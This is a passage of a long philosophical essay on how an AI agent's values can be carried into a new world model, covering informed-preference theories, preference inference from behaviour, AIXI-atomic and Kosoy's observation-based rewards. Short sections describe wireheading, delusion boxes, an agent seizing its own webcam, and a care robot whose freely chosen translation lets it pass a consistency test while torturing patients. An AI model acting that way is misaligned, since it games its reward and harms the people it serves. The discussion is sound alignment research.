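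Copying the informed person's desires would be a mistake. If you want to see a film, it's worth looking up when it starts, but a fully informed version of you already knows and has no wish to look it up. Peter Railton therefore identified a person's good with what his informed self would want his actual self to want. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. The film example comes from *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong essay that crazy88 co-wrote. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

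Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay, turns the idea into a procedure. It models how a person makes decisions, separates the person's ultimate values from their beliefs, replaces the beliefs with better ones, and runs the decision again. Someone about to drink a glass of bleach, believing it is water, would then choose water.

The procedure works for bleach and petrol because "water" means the same thing before and after the beliefs change. In an ontological crisis, someone has to translate the values into the new world model before the procedure can start. The villagers' case is harder still, because their model doesn't separate the value of an offering from the belief that it pleases a god.

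Informed-preference theories also have problems, and the essay discusses four objections that Sobel raised in 1994. One is that a person has many informed selves. The one at thirty may give different advice from the one at sixty, and it's unclear which to follow. The essay suggests letting the selves vote and trade in a parliament, an idea it takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One reader replied that nobody accepts a parliament as the final answer to how to compare different people's welfare, so it is odd to accept one within a single person.

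Two more objections start from the claim that you can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may make you unfit to judge another. An adviser would then have to live each life without remembering the others, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel thinks the adviser might no longer be able to judge each life fairly, or might go mad. The parliament avoids this memory loss because each member lives only one life, but crazy88 concedes that no member could then compare all the lives.

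Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to near-perfection might think ordinary people so limited that they would be better off dead. Yudkowsky replies that this reaction probably comes from the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to one's current situation. That habit produces circular preferences in experiments, so any procedure that ends in a consistent utility function has to remove it anyway.

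According to Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Murphy (1999) reports her view that the desires of a hypothetical self would lack authority over the actual one. Murphy also quotes Sobel's worry that the limitations these theories remove play a fundamental part in how we value things.

The doubt about authority is weaker for an agent that has actually changed its world model. The drinker who learns about the petrol doesn't have to defer to an imaginary adviser, because he now has the information himself. But an agent that must choose today which utility function to use after a discovery is still in the situation Rosati describes, since its better-informed self doesn't exist yet.

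The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to a related practice in their field, in which researchers try to remove the errors from people's choices and recover the preferences underneath. They think this assumes a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and that psychology gives little reason to believe such an agent exists. Suppose a customer takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria puts at the front of the counter. He may know everything about both, so it isn't obvious that he has an underlying preference for either. A defender of informed preferences can accept this and correct only plain errors of fact, such as the drinker's mistake about the petrol, which he would want corrected whether or not he has an inner rational agent.

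### How far correction may go

Someone who wants to protect old rankings can concede the petrol case but refuse to go much further. If an agent may drop any ranking that "rested on a mistake", with no limit on what counts as a mistake, it can justify any change of values. A reformer could present a new value as a correction by saying that the villagers were mistaken in thinking offerings worthwhile, or that the coin-collecting robot was mistaken in thinking coins worth collecting.

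It is easy to redescribe a change of values as a change of information. In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising are all compatible with stable underlying preferences. They attributed the changes in behavior to changes in people's information, including the prices and incomes they face. As a result, economists largely stopped discussing preference change. If changes of values can be explained this flexibly, requiring the agent to have "learned something" rules out very little.

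The philosopher David Enoch has a more general complaint about informed-preference theories, which Sobel discusses. It makes sense to replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if a person's desires make things good for her, Enoch sees no similar reason to improve the desires first. He suspects that theorists who do so are adjusting the procedure until it gives answers they already believe.

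Sobel answers with the example of an ice cream tasting. A careful tester has people cleanse their palates between flavours and varies the tasting order. This gives the tasters an accurate idea of each flavour, and the tester doesn't have to assume that any flavour is best. In Sobel's theory, information likewise ensures that a person's desire is a response to what the option is really like. His answer seems right about ice cream, and it suggests that an agent may correct its picture of an option but should then leave its own reaction uncorrected.

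A conservative could insist on a stricter rule based on Jeffrey's model, under which a correction is legitimate only if the old utilities imply the new ranking when combined with the right probabilities. The drinker meets this condition because the old utilities already included the −10. The villagers never assigned a utility to an offering without a god, so no correction to their ranking could meet it, and by default they would go on slaughtering goats. This is a serious drawback of the rule if all they ever wanted was to please the god.

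Williams also allows that a person who deliberates may imagine an outcome more vividly and lose the desire for it, even without having made a factual mistake. But he thinks it very plausible that a claim about what someone has reason to do is always false if it doesn't start from anything that person already cares about. His example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams also doesn't accept that someone with no interest in what he needs must have got a fact wrong. The villagers could satisfy Williams by reflecting on the meal and the goat, but not by adopting a reformer's aims.

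The influence of even accurate information may need a limit. Yudkowsky remarks that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want his present self's knowledge of this to count as a reason for giving him heroin. He suggests that a person's current values should judge possible future experiences, including the experience of having new desires fulfilled. This rules out the heroin, but it also restores much of the deference to earlier values that informed-preference theories were meant to reduce.

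### Inferring values from mistaken choices

To correct an agent's mistakes, we have to know which of its choices rested on them. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) tried to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from where the person goes to eat.

The agents walk around a grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. An agent may have false beliefs about which places are open. It may also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Such an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to it now. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to it now. When the thirtieth day comes, it switches to the $100.

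A naive agent doesn't foresee these changes of mind. In one example, Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar preferences but knows she would give in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The researchers then worked backwards. They described an agent θ by its utilities, its beliefs, its type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), how steeply it discounts and how randomly it acts. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible agent after observing a sequence of actions a:

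P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ)

If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have taken the detour to avoid doughnuts, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was shut. Under the model, the detour suggests a strong liking for noodles only if she believed the shop was open. Otherwise, it gives no information about how much she likes them.

Three experiments compared the model with people. In the first, 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had already seen it choose the café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, participants did not have this background, and 31 explained Alice's route while 40 explained Beth's. The participants and the model agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation for each route, and both rated false beliefs and simple preferences as more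 likely than inconsistency.

In the third experiment, 50 participants saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of participants judged that it did. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but their margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The result is still informative because a simple count of choices would have favoured doughnuts, yet about half of the participants judged that the agent preferred the café.

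In the experiments, the model's interpretations of behaviour roughly matched people's, but this doesn't show that either were correct, since the agents on the grid had no preferences except any the researchers may have written for them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

The model can separate beliefs from preferences because its designers limited the kinds of mistake an agent could make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without such limits. They represent a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R describes what the person wants, and the planner p turns those wants into behaviour, including any biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

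Their first result is that any reward function fits any behaviour. For whatever R you like, there is a planner that ignores R and produces exactly what the person does. Applied to the man with the bottle, this allows explanations such as the following:

| What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| Gin | Sensibly, but he is wrong about the bottle |
| Petrol | Sensibly, and he knows what the bottle holds |
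| To avoid gin | He thinks it is gin and always does what he least wants |
| Nothing | He drinks from the bottle regardless |

Watching him in more situations wouldn't settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. An agent that replayed its own past behaviour to recover its values would have the same difficulty. A guess can also go badly wrong, because whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible.

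Scientists usually deal with such an excess of explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help, using as their measure of simplicity the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Given a planner p, define its negative by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A person who pursues R with planner p behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite of R but plans as if they wanted R. The second description is only a few symbols longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact reverse.

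Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the true one. For example, we could say that a person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the largest immediate reward, so nobody ever makes a mistake. A realistic explanation has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd explanations are simpler but don't prove it, and all their results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language. The result about reversing values needs only the short proof above.

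They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that behaviour alone can't supply these. People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they presumably share many such assumptions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions amount to a very strong assumption of this kind. An observer who assumes that an agent meets them can recover the agent's utilities from how it ranks gambles.

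An agent with an explicit utility function, like the coin-collecting robot, largely escapes this difficulty because it can inspect its own program. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with a poker game in which the same action could serve opposite goals. Alice holds a strong hand, but Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand.

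If we could read Alice's program, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But we would have to be sure that a variable labelled "cards" refers to cards, and an ontological crisis puts exactly that in doubt. Even if the villagers could inspect their whole utility function, they would find a single entry for "offering made, god pleased".

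*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who repeatedly choose between two options under uncertainty. It makes the modest assumption that they are weighing two kinds of mistake against each other. It finds that an observer can identify this trade-off more easily when the decisions are more uncertain, and can sometimes identify it exactly even if the people don't decide optimally.

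The drinker shows why uncertainty might help. Suppose we know that gin is worth 1 to him and water 0.5, and we want to know the utility x of petrol. If every bottle has an accurate label, he always refuses petrol, and x could be −10 or −1,000. If the labels are unreliable, we can look for the probability of gin, p, at which he is indifferent between the bottle and water:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × x = 0.5

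If he switches at about 95.5 per cent, x is −10, but if he switches only at 99.95 per cent, x is about −1,000. The method assumes that we know how confident he is and that he was uncertain about the relevant fact. The villagers never doubted that an offering would please the god, so we can't infer from their choices how much they would value an offering if there were no god.

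## Doing without a translation, or denying that any is correct

Yudkowsky's rescue principle, de Blanc's method and the informed-preference theories all give the agent new values for its new model. Some writers think the agent doesn't need new values, because it can either keep using its old model to judge what matters or define its values in terms of something that every model includes. Dai raised the bleaker possibility that the agent needs to translate its old values but no translation is acceptable.

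### Predicting with one model and valuing with another

Dai found it rather clever that people keep valuing things in terms of their everyday model of the world and use physics only to improve some of their predictions. Someone can use modern physics to launch a satellite without deciding which movements of particles amount to pain, or which particles are her. But Dai doubted that this approach would work in a future where people have countless copies of themselves or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries.

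The coin-collecting robot could do the same if its owner left both models in place. It would predict with particles, summarise each prediction in everyday terms, and apply its old utility function to the summary. If m(w) is the everyday description of an arrangement of particles w, an action a is worth

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) u(m(w)), summed over all w

The utility function u never changes, but m maps each new situation to an old one, so m is a translation map and u(m(w)) is a pull-back. This pull-back passes the order-preservation test if every everyday description fits at least one arrangement of particles. The robot therefore still needs a translation, which it now applies when it summarises its predictions.

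One of Dai's readers replied that an agent already has such a map. One process turns the world into the agent's picture of it, and another turns that picture into a judgement. Together they map the world to a judgement, so the agent's values applied to the real world all along. Dai asked what the first process could be, since it would have to accept any possible state of the world. The reader answered that people gradually learn how their judgements depend on the world, and that their preferences aren't undefined just because nobody can write the process down yet. On this view, the sense of crisis comes later, when people examine the process in detail and dislike some of what it does.

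They may well dislike it. If m is whatever the robot's camera and software do, a chocolate coin in gold foil counts as a coin whenever the software labels it one. The combined process therefore preserves the robot's old errors along with its old judgements. To remove the errors, the robot would need some idea of what its old picture was supposed to represent. The reader accepted that people will want to make such improvements and may not know which ones to make. Dai's question also still needs an answer, because an arrangement of particles that contains no robot produces no picture.

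### An agent that can only believe in atoms

An agent that also kept its old model for prediction would go wrong in a stranger way. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal seems easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

The agent is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that could predict its sensations and rewards from its actions. Its programmers can't tell it to maximise diamond, because a program could predict the output of AIXI's webcam perfectly without containing anything they would recognise as an atom. The variant, AIXI-atomic, therefore considers only programs that simulate universes of classical atoms, as in the physics of about 1900.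 Each simulation represents a carbon atom as an item of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The agent counts the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A fixed rule converts the light reaching a simulated webcam into the data the agent should expect to receive.

AIXI-atomic can never have an ontological crisis, because its utility function covers every universe it can believe in. The real universe is not one of these, but the agent still has to explain the results of quantum experiments. According to Arbital, its simplest explanation is that the universe of classical atoms contains an enormous computer, also built from atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The diamonds the agent sees are then only part of a simulation, so it tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside, and it is hard to say what it would do.

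Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, and considers this metaphor exact. To see why, suppose an agent compares two actions a and b:

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(h) [U(h, a) − U(h, b)], summed over all h

Here h is a hypothesis about the universe, and U(h, a) is the utility the agent expects from a if h is true. A quantum hypothesis doesn't affect the agent's choice if the agent gives it a probability of zero, or if U is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that can't believe in a quantum universe therefore acts like one that believes in it but doesn't care what happens there. Even if the second agent were nearly certain that it lived in a quantum universe, it would give up a tonne of diamond there for a one in a billion chance of a single diamond in a non-quantum one.

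AIXI-atomic passes the order-preservation test because it has kept its utility function, every situation is its own counterpart, and it still ranks atomic universes with more diamond above those with less. Its designers made their mistake earlier, when they limited what it could believe.

Giving the agent today's physics instead might only postpone the problem, since physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may find something more fundamental. The agent could ask its programmers how to reinterpret its goal, but if it represents programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it may not be able to find any in its new world model.

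People avoid AIXI-atomic's mistake by using several models at once. Arbital predicts that a realistic agent will do this too, thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. But Arbital reports no known proposal for doing probability theory with such multi-level maps, even with unlimited computing power. Arbital also predicts that the difficulty will arise long before the agent discovers new physics, as soon as the agent finds a more efficient way to represent a diamond. The agent would then need rules to connect its levels, such as identifying carbon atoms by their six protons, and those rules would again be a translation.

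### Values defined on what every model shares

An agent's possible sequences of sensations stay the same when its world model changes. De Blanc points out that a utility function defined entirely on sensations would therefore avoid ontological crises. AIXI has such a utility function, since it maximises the values that arrive through its reward channel.

De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. Arbital suggests that if AIXI wanted pictures of diamonds, it might build a second agent to seize its webcam and show it some. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) includes two such problems among the common criticisms of reinforcement learning: wireheading, in which an agent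 takes control of its own reward signal, and the delusion box, in which it feeds itself false observations.

An agent can also care about things it will never perceive. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice may never see the result, but she could check it. Kosoy therefore lets value depend on what an agent could find out by experiment, whether or not it ever does.

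Kosoy first considers defining rewards on a model's hidden states, as de Blanc does, but two hidden states can then have different rewards even though no experiment could tell them apart. An agent might therefore never learn which action is best, even if none of its actions were irreversible. She compares this to Alice valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything else in the world.

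Kosoy's solution is to identify each state with its observable consequences. What she calls an instrumental state specifies, for each action, how likely each observation is and which instrumental state would follow it, and so on without end. Two states that give the same predictions for every course of action are the same instrumental state, whatever a model calls them. Every model with the agent's actions and observations then assigns an instrumental state σ(j) to each of its own states j, so a single reward function r covers all of them:

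u(j) = r(σ(j))

When the agent changes its model, σ changes but r does not, and there is nothing to translate.

Kosoy requires r to be affine, which means that the reward of a mixture of states is the average of their rewards. An agent can't distinguish a mixture of instrumental states from a lottery over them, and under von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes.

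This requirement is stricter than it sounds. Suppose an agent has two sealed boxes, each of which may hold a coin, and opening either one destroys the contents of the other. If the boxes are equally likely to be both full or both empty, the agent has an even chance of finding a coin whichever it opens. The same is true if exactly one box is full and each is equally likely to be the one. No experiment can distinguish these two lotteries, so they must have the same reward:

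½ r(both full) + ½ r(both empty) = ½ r(only left full) + ½ r(only right full)

The agent can value the number of coins, which gives 1 on each side, but not whether the boxes match, which gives 1 on the left and 0 on the right. If its old model listed the four cases separately and it ranked both matching cases above both mismatched ones, no instrumental reward function could pass the order-preservation test.

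The function r must also be continuous, so states whose predictions agree for long enough must have nearly equal rewards. This rules out a reward of 1 for a lamp that burns forever and 0 for one that eventually goes out, since a lamp that goes out after a billion years gives the same predictions until then.

Kosoy proves that for every continuous affine reward function there is an experiment that is certain to end in any environment and whose average score equals the reward of the state the agent started in. Conversely, any such experiment with a bounded score defines a continuous affine reward function.

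With the boxes, the agent could pick one at random, open it, and score 2 if it finds a coin and 0 if it doesn't. If the left box holds a coin with probability p and the right box with probability q, the average score is

½ × 2p + ½ × 2q = p + q

which is the expected number of coins. An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. If exactly one box is full, the agent scores 0 or 2 and never the correct 1, and it can't repeat the experiment because the coins are gone.

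Kosoy describes a similar difficulty for Clippy, an agent that wants paperclips and can make them inside a closed box by pulling levers. Clippy can open a shutter to see the metal, but opening it makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the metal's shape. Clippy should therefore look occasionally while it learns how the levers work, and otherwise keep its paperclips hidden. An agent that valued only the sight of paperclips would have no reason to make paperclips it could never see.

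This approach prevents an agent from valuing a difference that no experiment would reveal. The indistinguishable rooms A and B are a single instrumental state, so an agent that preferred A must become indifferent, and its new ranking fails the test. Likewise, the widow can't prefer her husband's ring to a perfect copy.

Kosoy also considers a broader class of rewards that depend on the agent's past observations as well as its current state. With such a reward, the widow could prefer the ring she has never let out of her sight, as long as she remembers which one it is. But any behaviour is optimal for some reward in this class, so Kosoy thinks the narrower class may be a better model of goal-directed behaviour.

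The restriction is harder to accept for the agent's own death than for differences nobody could ever detect, which some people will think aren't worth caring about. If an agent receives the same signal forever after it dies, every death is the same instrumental state and has the same reward. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking the bullets with its body. Anyone still alive could check whether the person survived, but the person's survival can't affect the reward the robot assigns to its own destruction. She considers letting the robot carry on as a "ghost" that observes the world without affecting it, but thinks this is too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour.

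An agent that starts with values defined on a single model would also need to convert them into an instrumental reward function. The old values fix r for the instrumental states that correspond to the old model's states, and usually many affine functions agree with them there. Kosoy suggests choosing the extension that changes least from state to state, but warns that there is often more than one. She also suggests choosing the one with the shortest description. She sees no reason to expect de Blanc's method to produce a function that meets her conditions. So the coin-collecting robot would still need one translation, but no more as long as its actions and observations stayed the same.

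Computations are another candidate for what all models share. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel let the description of the physical world vary between hypotheses and use a mathematical operation called the bridge transform to determine which computations the physical universe carries out. For example, an agent that valued the computations in a happy mind could in principle look for them in a world of atoms or quantum fields.

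### Whether any translation is good enough

Dai wondered whether the problem might have no solution. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would reject a translation scheme that didn't rest on some principle. But evolution built their everyday world model piecemeal and without foresight, so there may be no principled way to translate from it to physics. If other approaches to moral philosophy also failed, people would have good reason for existential angst. Dai acknowledged that it might be too early for despair.

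Another reader drew the opposite conclusion. If the only requirement is that the robot still collects change in the house it was built for, a great many utility functions meet it. The reader doubted that adding requirements would ever rule out all of them, unless one requirement was that the translated morality be the only possible one.

Dai's demand for a principle comes close to that exception, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Many translations may preserve the old ranking, with no good reason to choose any one of them. With the two identical rooms, for example, an agent that refuses to choose arbitrarily has to reject both maps.

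Mathematicians sometimes face a similar choice when they extend a definition. A function can be differentiated once or twice, and there are several ways to define differentiating it half a time. The Riemann–Liouville and Caputo definitions both agree with ordinary differentiation for whole numbers. But for the constant function 1, starting from zero, the first gives 1/√(πx) and the second gives 0. Mathematicians use whichever suits their purpose, and few worry about which is the real half-derivative. Someone deciding what counts as pain in an unfamiliar kind of mind may find it harder to set aside the question of which definition is correct.

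Dai also asked whether anyone had ever come through an ontological crisis successfully. A reader offered free will as an example. When people learn that humans are physical systems, some deny it, some revise their idea of free will to fit, and some conclude that free will was a confused idea from the start. People tend to count the response they agree with as the successful one, and the reader saw no other clear standard.

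Some despair may arise only because human feelings are tied to the everyday picture of the world. Arbital compares a person who feels nothing for a collection of atoms to an agent that cares only about fundamental carbon. But this doesn't address Dai's argument, which was about whether any translation could be principled enough, regardless of how people feel about atoms.

Even if Dai is right, it doesn't follow that people should stop valuing things. A utility function that is zero everywhere would also be arbitrary, and it would fail the order-preservation test. The dislike of arbitrariness is only one preference among many, and most people would presumably accept a slightly arbitrary definition of pain rather than stop caring whether anyone is in pain. If two functions differ only over half-melted coins, the robot's owner can pick one at random and the robot will still collect his change.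 In the two-room case, though, a random choice has an even chance of leaving the agent in the room it wanted to avoid.

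## Which situations in the new model count as the old ones

The order-preservation test compares old situations with their counterparts in the new model, so its result depends on the choice of counterparts. An agent that chooses them after settling on its new values can make almost any values pass.

### How almost any ranking can pass

A ranking sorts situations into levels, with tied situations on the same level. Suppose the old ranking has n levels, numbered from 1 (worst) to n (best), and the new one has at least n. Pick one situation from each of n levels of the new ranking, and label them x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from worst to best. If an old situation a is on level k, let its counterpart c(a) be xₖ. Higher old levels then always map to higher new ones, and tied situations stay tied, so the new ranking passes.

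The proof never mentions what any of the situations are like. If the new ranking has fewer than n levels, no choice of counterparts will work, because n situations that the agent strictly ranked need n different levels. So if the agent may choose its counterparts freely, passing shows only that the new ranking draws enough distinctions. (Rankings with infinitely many levels need more than a count. If the old ranking rises for ever from a worst level, it can't fit into one that falls for ever from a best level.)

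For example, a care robot ranks four states of a patient, from comfort down to agony. Then it learns some neuroscience and describes the patient by the firing rate of certain pain fibres. Its new utility function equals the firing rate, so it wants the rate as high as possible.

| Old situation | Old utility | Obvious counterpart | Reversed counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 3 | 0 firings a second | 60 firings a second |
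| Sore | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| In pain | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| In agony | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Matching each old situation to its obvious counterpart in the new model gives utilities of 0, 5, 20 and 60, and the robot fails the test completely. Reversing the matches gives 60, 20, 5 and 0, and the robot passes, although it would torture its patients.

The robot fails the stricter test on gambles if each old situation's counterpart must be a single new situation, because 60, 20, 5 and 0 have the wrong spacing. But de Blanc's method sometimes makes a gamble the counterpart of an old situation, and if the robot may do the same, it can fix the spacing. For each old situation a, the counterpart can be a gamble that gives 60 firings a second with probability u(a)/3 and none otherwise. Its expected utility is 60 × u(a)/3 = 20u(a), so the robot ranks every gamble as before. The stricter test is therefore even easier to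 cheat, since this works for any new utility function with at least two levels, provided the old model had finitely many situations.

### Newman and Putnam on structure

The mathematician Max Newman found the same weakness in Bertrand Russell's theory that people can know the structure of the world beyond their experience but nothing else about it. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman explained structure with a drawing of a group of people, using a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

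Suppose four people form a ring in which each knows only their two neighbours. Saying that acquaintance arranges them in a ring is informative, but saying that some relation or other does is not, because that is true of any four things, however unrelated. A relation can be a bare list of pairs, and anyone can list the pairs that make a ring. By the same argument, Russell's claim that some relation gives the world a certain structure is informative only about how many things the world contains. Newman thought the only way to avoid this was to deny that every list of pairs counts as a relation.

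The claim that some choice of counterparts preserves the old order is uninformative for the same reason. Its truth depends only on how many levels the new ranking has. To learn more, someone has to specify the counterparts first.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam extended the difficulty to language as a whole. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) used theorems of logic to argue that even if scientists had a complete theory and the correct value of every quantity they could ever measure, their words would still have unintended interpretations. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* summarises a simpler version, in which "cat" might apply to cherries. Suppose we pair each cat with a cherry and reinterpret every name and description to apply to the partner of whatever it applied to before. "Tibbles is asleep" is now about a cherry, but it is true in exactly the same circumstances as before.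 The same goes for every other sentence, so a list of true sentences can't determine what "cat" refers to.

Putnam thought the argument refuted a kind of realism on which words correspond to a world independent of minds. He did not conclude that "cat" might really mean cherries. David Lewis defended realism by distinguishing natural classes of things from arbitrary ones, a reply that van Fraassen (1997) discusses in *Putnam's Paradox*. Cats presumably form a more natural class than the cherries paired with them.

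Requiring a natural match would stop the care robot from matching agony with a random assortment of brain states. It might not stop the reversed match, in which agony corresponds to a low firing rate, since a low rate is as natural as a high one. The reversed match is wrong because burns and broken bones raise the firing rate, and patients then scream.

### Four ways to find a carbon atom

Arbital's diamond-seeking agent makes a good test case because the right answer seems obvious. In its old model, atoms have no parts. Suppose that, unlike AIXI-atomic, it can adopt nuclear physics. By common sense, a carbon atom was an atom with six protons in its nucleus all along, so the agent should keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports no known formula for it.

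The agent could match a situation in the old model to one in the new model if both produce the same observations. Diamonds glitter and scratch glass in both models. But if the agent has only a webcam, a good photograph of a diamond matches too. Better instruments could tell the photograph from a diamond, but they would also reveal where the models disagree. In the physics of 1900, a hot object should give off unlimited energy as ultraviolet light. No arrangement of protons and electrons does this, so if the observations must match exactly, a hot diamond in the old model has no counterpart in the new one. To match it, the agent would have to ignore the observations its old model got wrong.

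The agent could instead look for what caused its old labels. On the causal theory of reference, which Putnam and Saul Kripke developed, a word refers to whatever its first users were in contact with when they introduced it, even if they described it wrongly. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagined a Twin Earth where a different compound, XYZ, looks and behaves like water in everyday use, and argued that "water" refers to different substances on the two planets. Likewise, the agent's label "carbon" would refer to whatever was in the samples its programmers showed it, and those atoms had six protons.

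Arbital discusses one such rule, which identifies diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. But a picture has many causes, including the camera, the light, the stone, and the heat and pressure that formed the stone. Arbital also cites a warning from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a distant superintelligence could simulate the agent and so become the most probable cause of the agent's pictures.

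Even if the agent settles on the stone, the stone belongs to many kinds. Philosophers call this the "qua problem". Norton (2010) explains in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* that someone who points at a furry animal and says "cat" might be naming cats, furry things or living things. Pointing at a diamond could introduce a word for carbon, crystals or gemstones. Rivat (2025) says in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* that the causal theory also makes it too easy to refer to something, because nearly everything has some cause. If the villagers had introduced their god's name for whatever brings good harvests, the name would refer to rain and soil.

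A description can narrow the choice. The agent's old model described carbon atoms as bonding to four others, forming hard crystals and having no parts. Nothing in nuclear physics fits the whole description, because every atom has parts, so the agent has to accept the best fit. Norton explains that this is safe when the possible answers are far enough apart that a small error doesn't change which one fits best. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, the bag contains ten coins, because there can't be 10.2 coins. Protons also come in whole numbers. Carbon has six, boron has five and nitrogen has seven. Neither boron nor nitrogen forms diamonds, so the agent can still identify carbon despite the mistake about parts.

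Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, similarly argues that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise but that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate. Someone still has to decide how much each part of a definition matters. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that a fixed position was part of what Copernicus's opponents meant by "earth", so that in their sense the earth couldn't move. If the agent treated "has no parts" as equally essential to carbon, it would conclude that carbon doesn't exist.

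The last possibility is to match things by their structural role, as de Blanc does. In the old model, a carbon atom in a diamond is bound to four others of its own kind, but so is a silicon atom in a silicon crystal. Arbital suggests a fuller description, in which each atom also contains six of each of three kinds of smaller things. That excludes silicon (and carbon-14, which has eight neutrons). But a computer could simulate a diamond with parts arranged in exactly the same pattern. To exclude the simulation, the agent must require the parts to be connected by chemical bonds, and then it has to find the counterpart of a bond in the new model.

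For a diamond on a laboratory bench, all four rules can lead to atoms with six protons, and one rule can often correct another's mistakes. The philosopher Stathis Psillos combines two of them, using causal contact to find candidates and a description of what they do to choose among them. Rivat objects that this can leave too many candidates at different scales. For example, Galileo's word "heaviness" might refer to a property of falling stones, a force between the stones and the earth, or the curvature of space-time. Rivat recommends considering only things that one can specify under the conditions where the old theory predicts accurately. The agent's old model was accurate about chemistry, so it should look for things the size of atoms, not the quarks inside them.

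### A preference for mass

Newton's word "mass" is a harder case than carbon because physics offers two good candidates. A body's proper mass, m, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass, M, grows with its speed v:

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

Newtonians believed that a body's mass doesn't depend on who measures it, which is true of proper mass. They also believed that momentum equals mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass at high speeds but not of proper mass. Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that there is no fact about which of the two they meant. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that "mass" partially referred to both.

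Suppose an agent that believes in Newtonian physics wants to own as much mass as possible. It ranks a 10 kg ball at rest above a 7 kg ball moving at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and the moving ball above a 6 kg ball at rest. After learning relativity, it can match each old situation to a new one by setting either the ball's rest mass, m, or its relativistic mass, M, equal to the old mass. For the moving ball, M is 5/3 of m.

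| Old situation | Counterpart with the same proper mass | Counterpart with the same relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg, at rest | m = 10, M = 10 | m = 10, M = 10 |
| 7 kg, at 0.8c | m = 7, M = 11.7 | m = 4.2, M = 7 |
| 6 kg, at rest | m = 6, M = 6 | m = 6, M = 6 |

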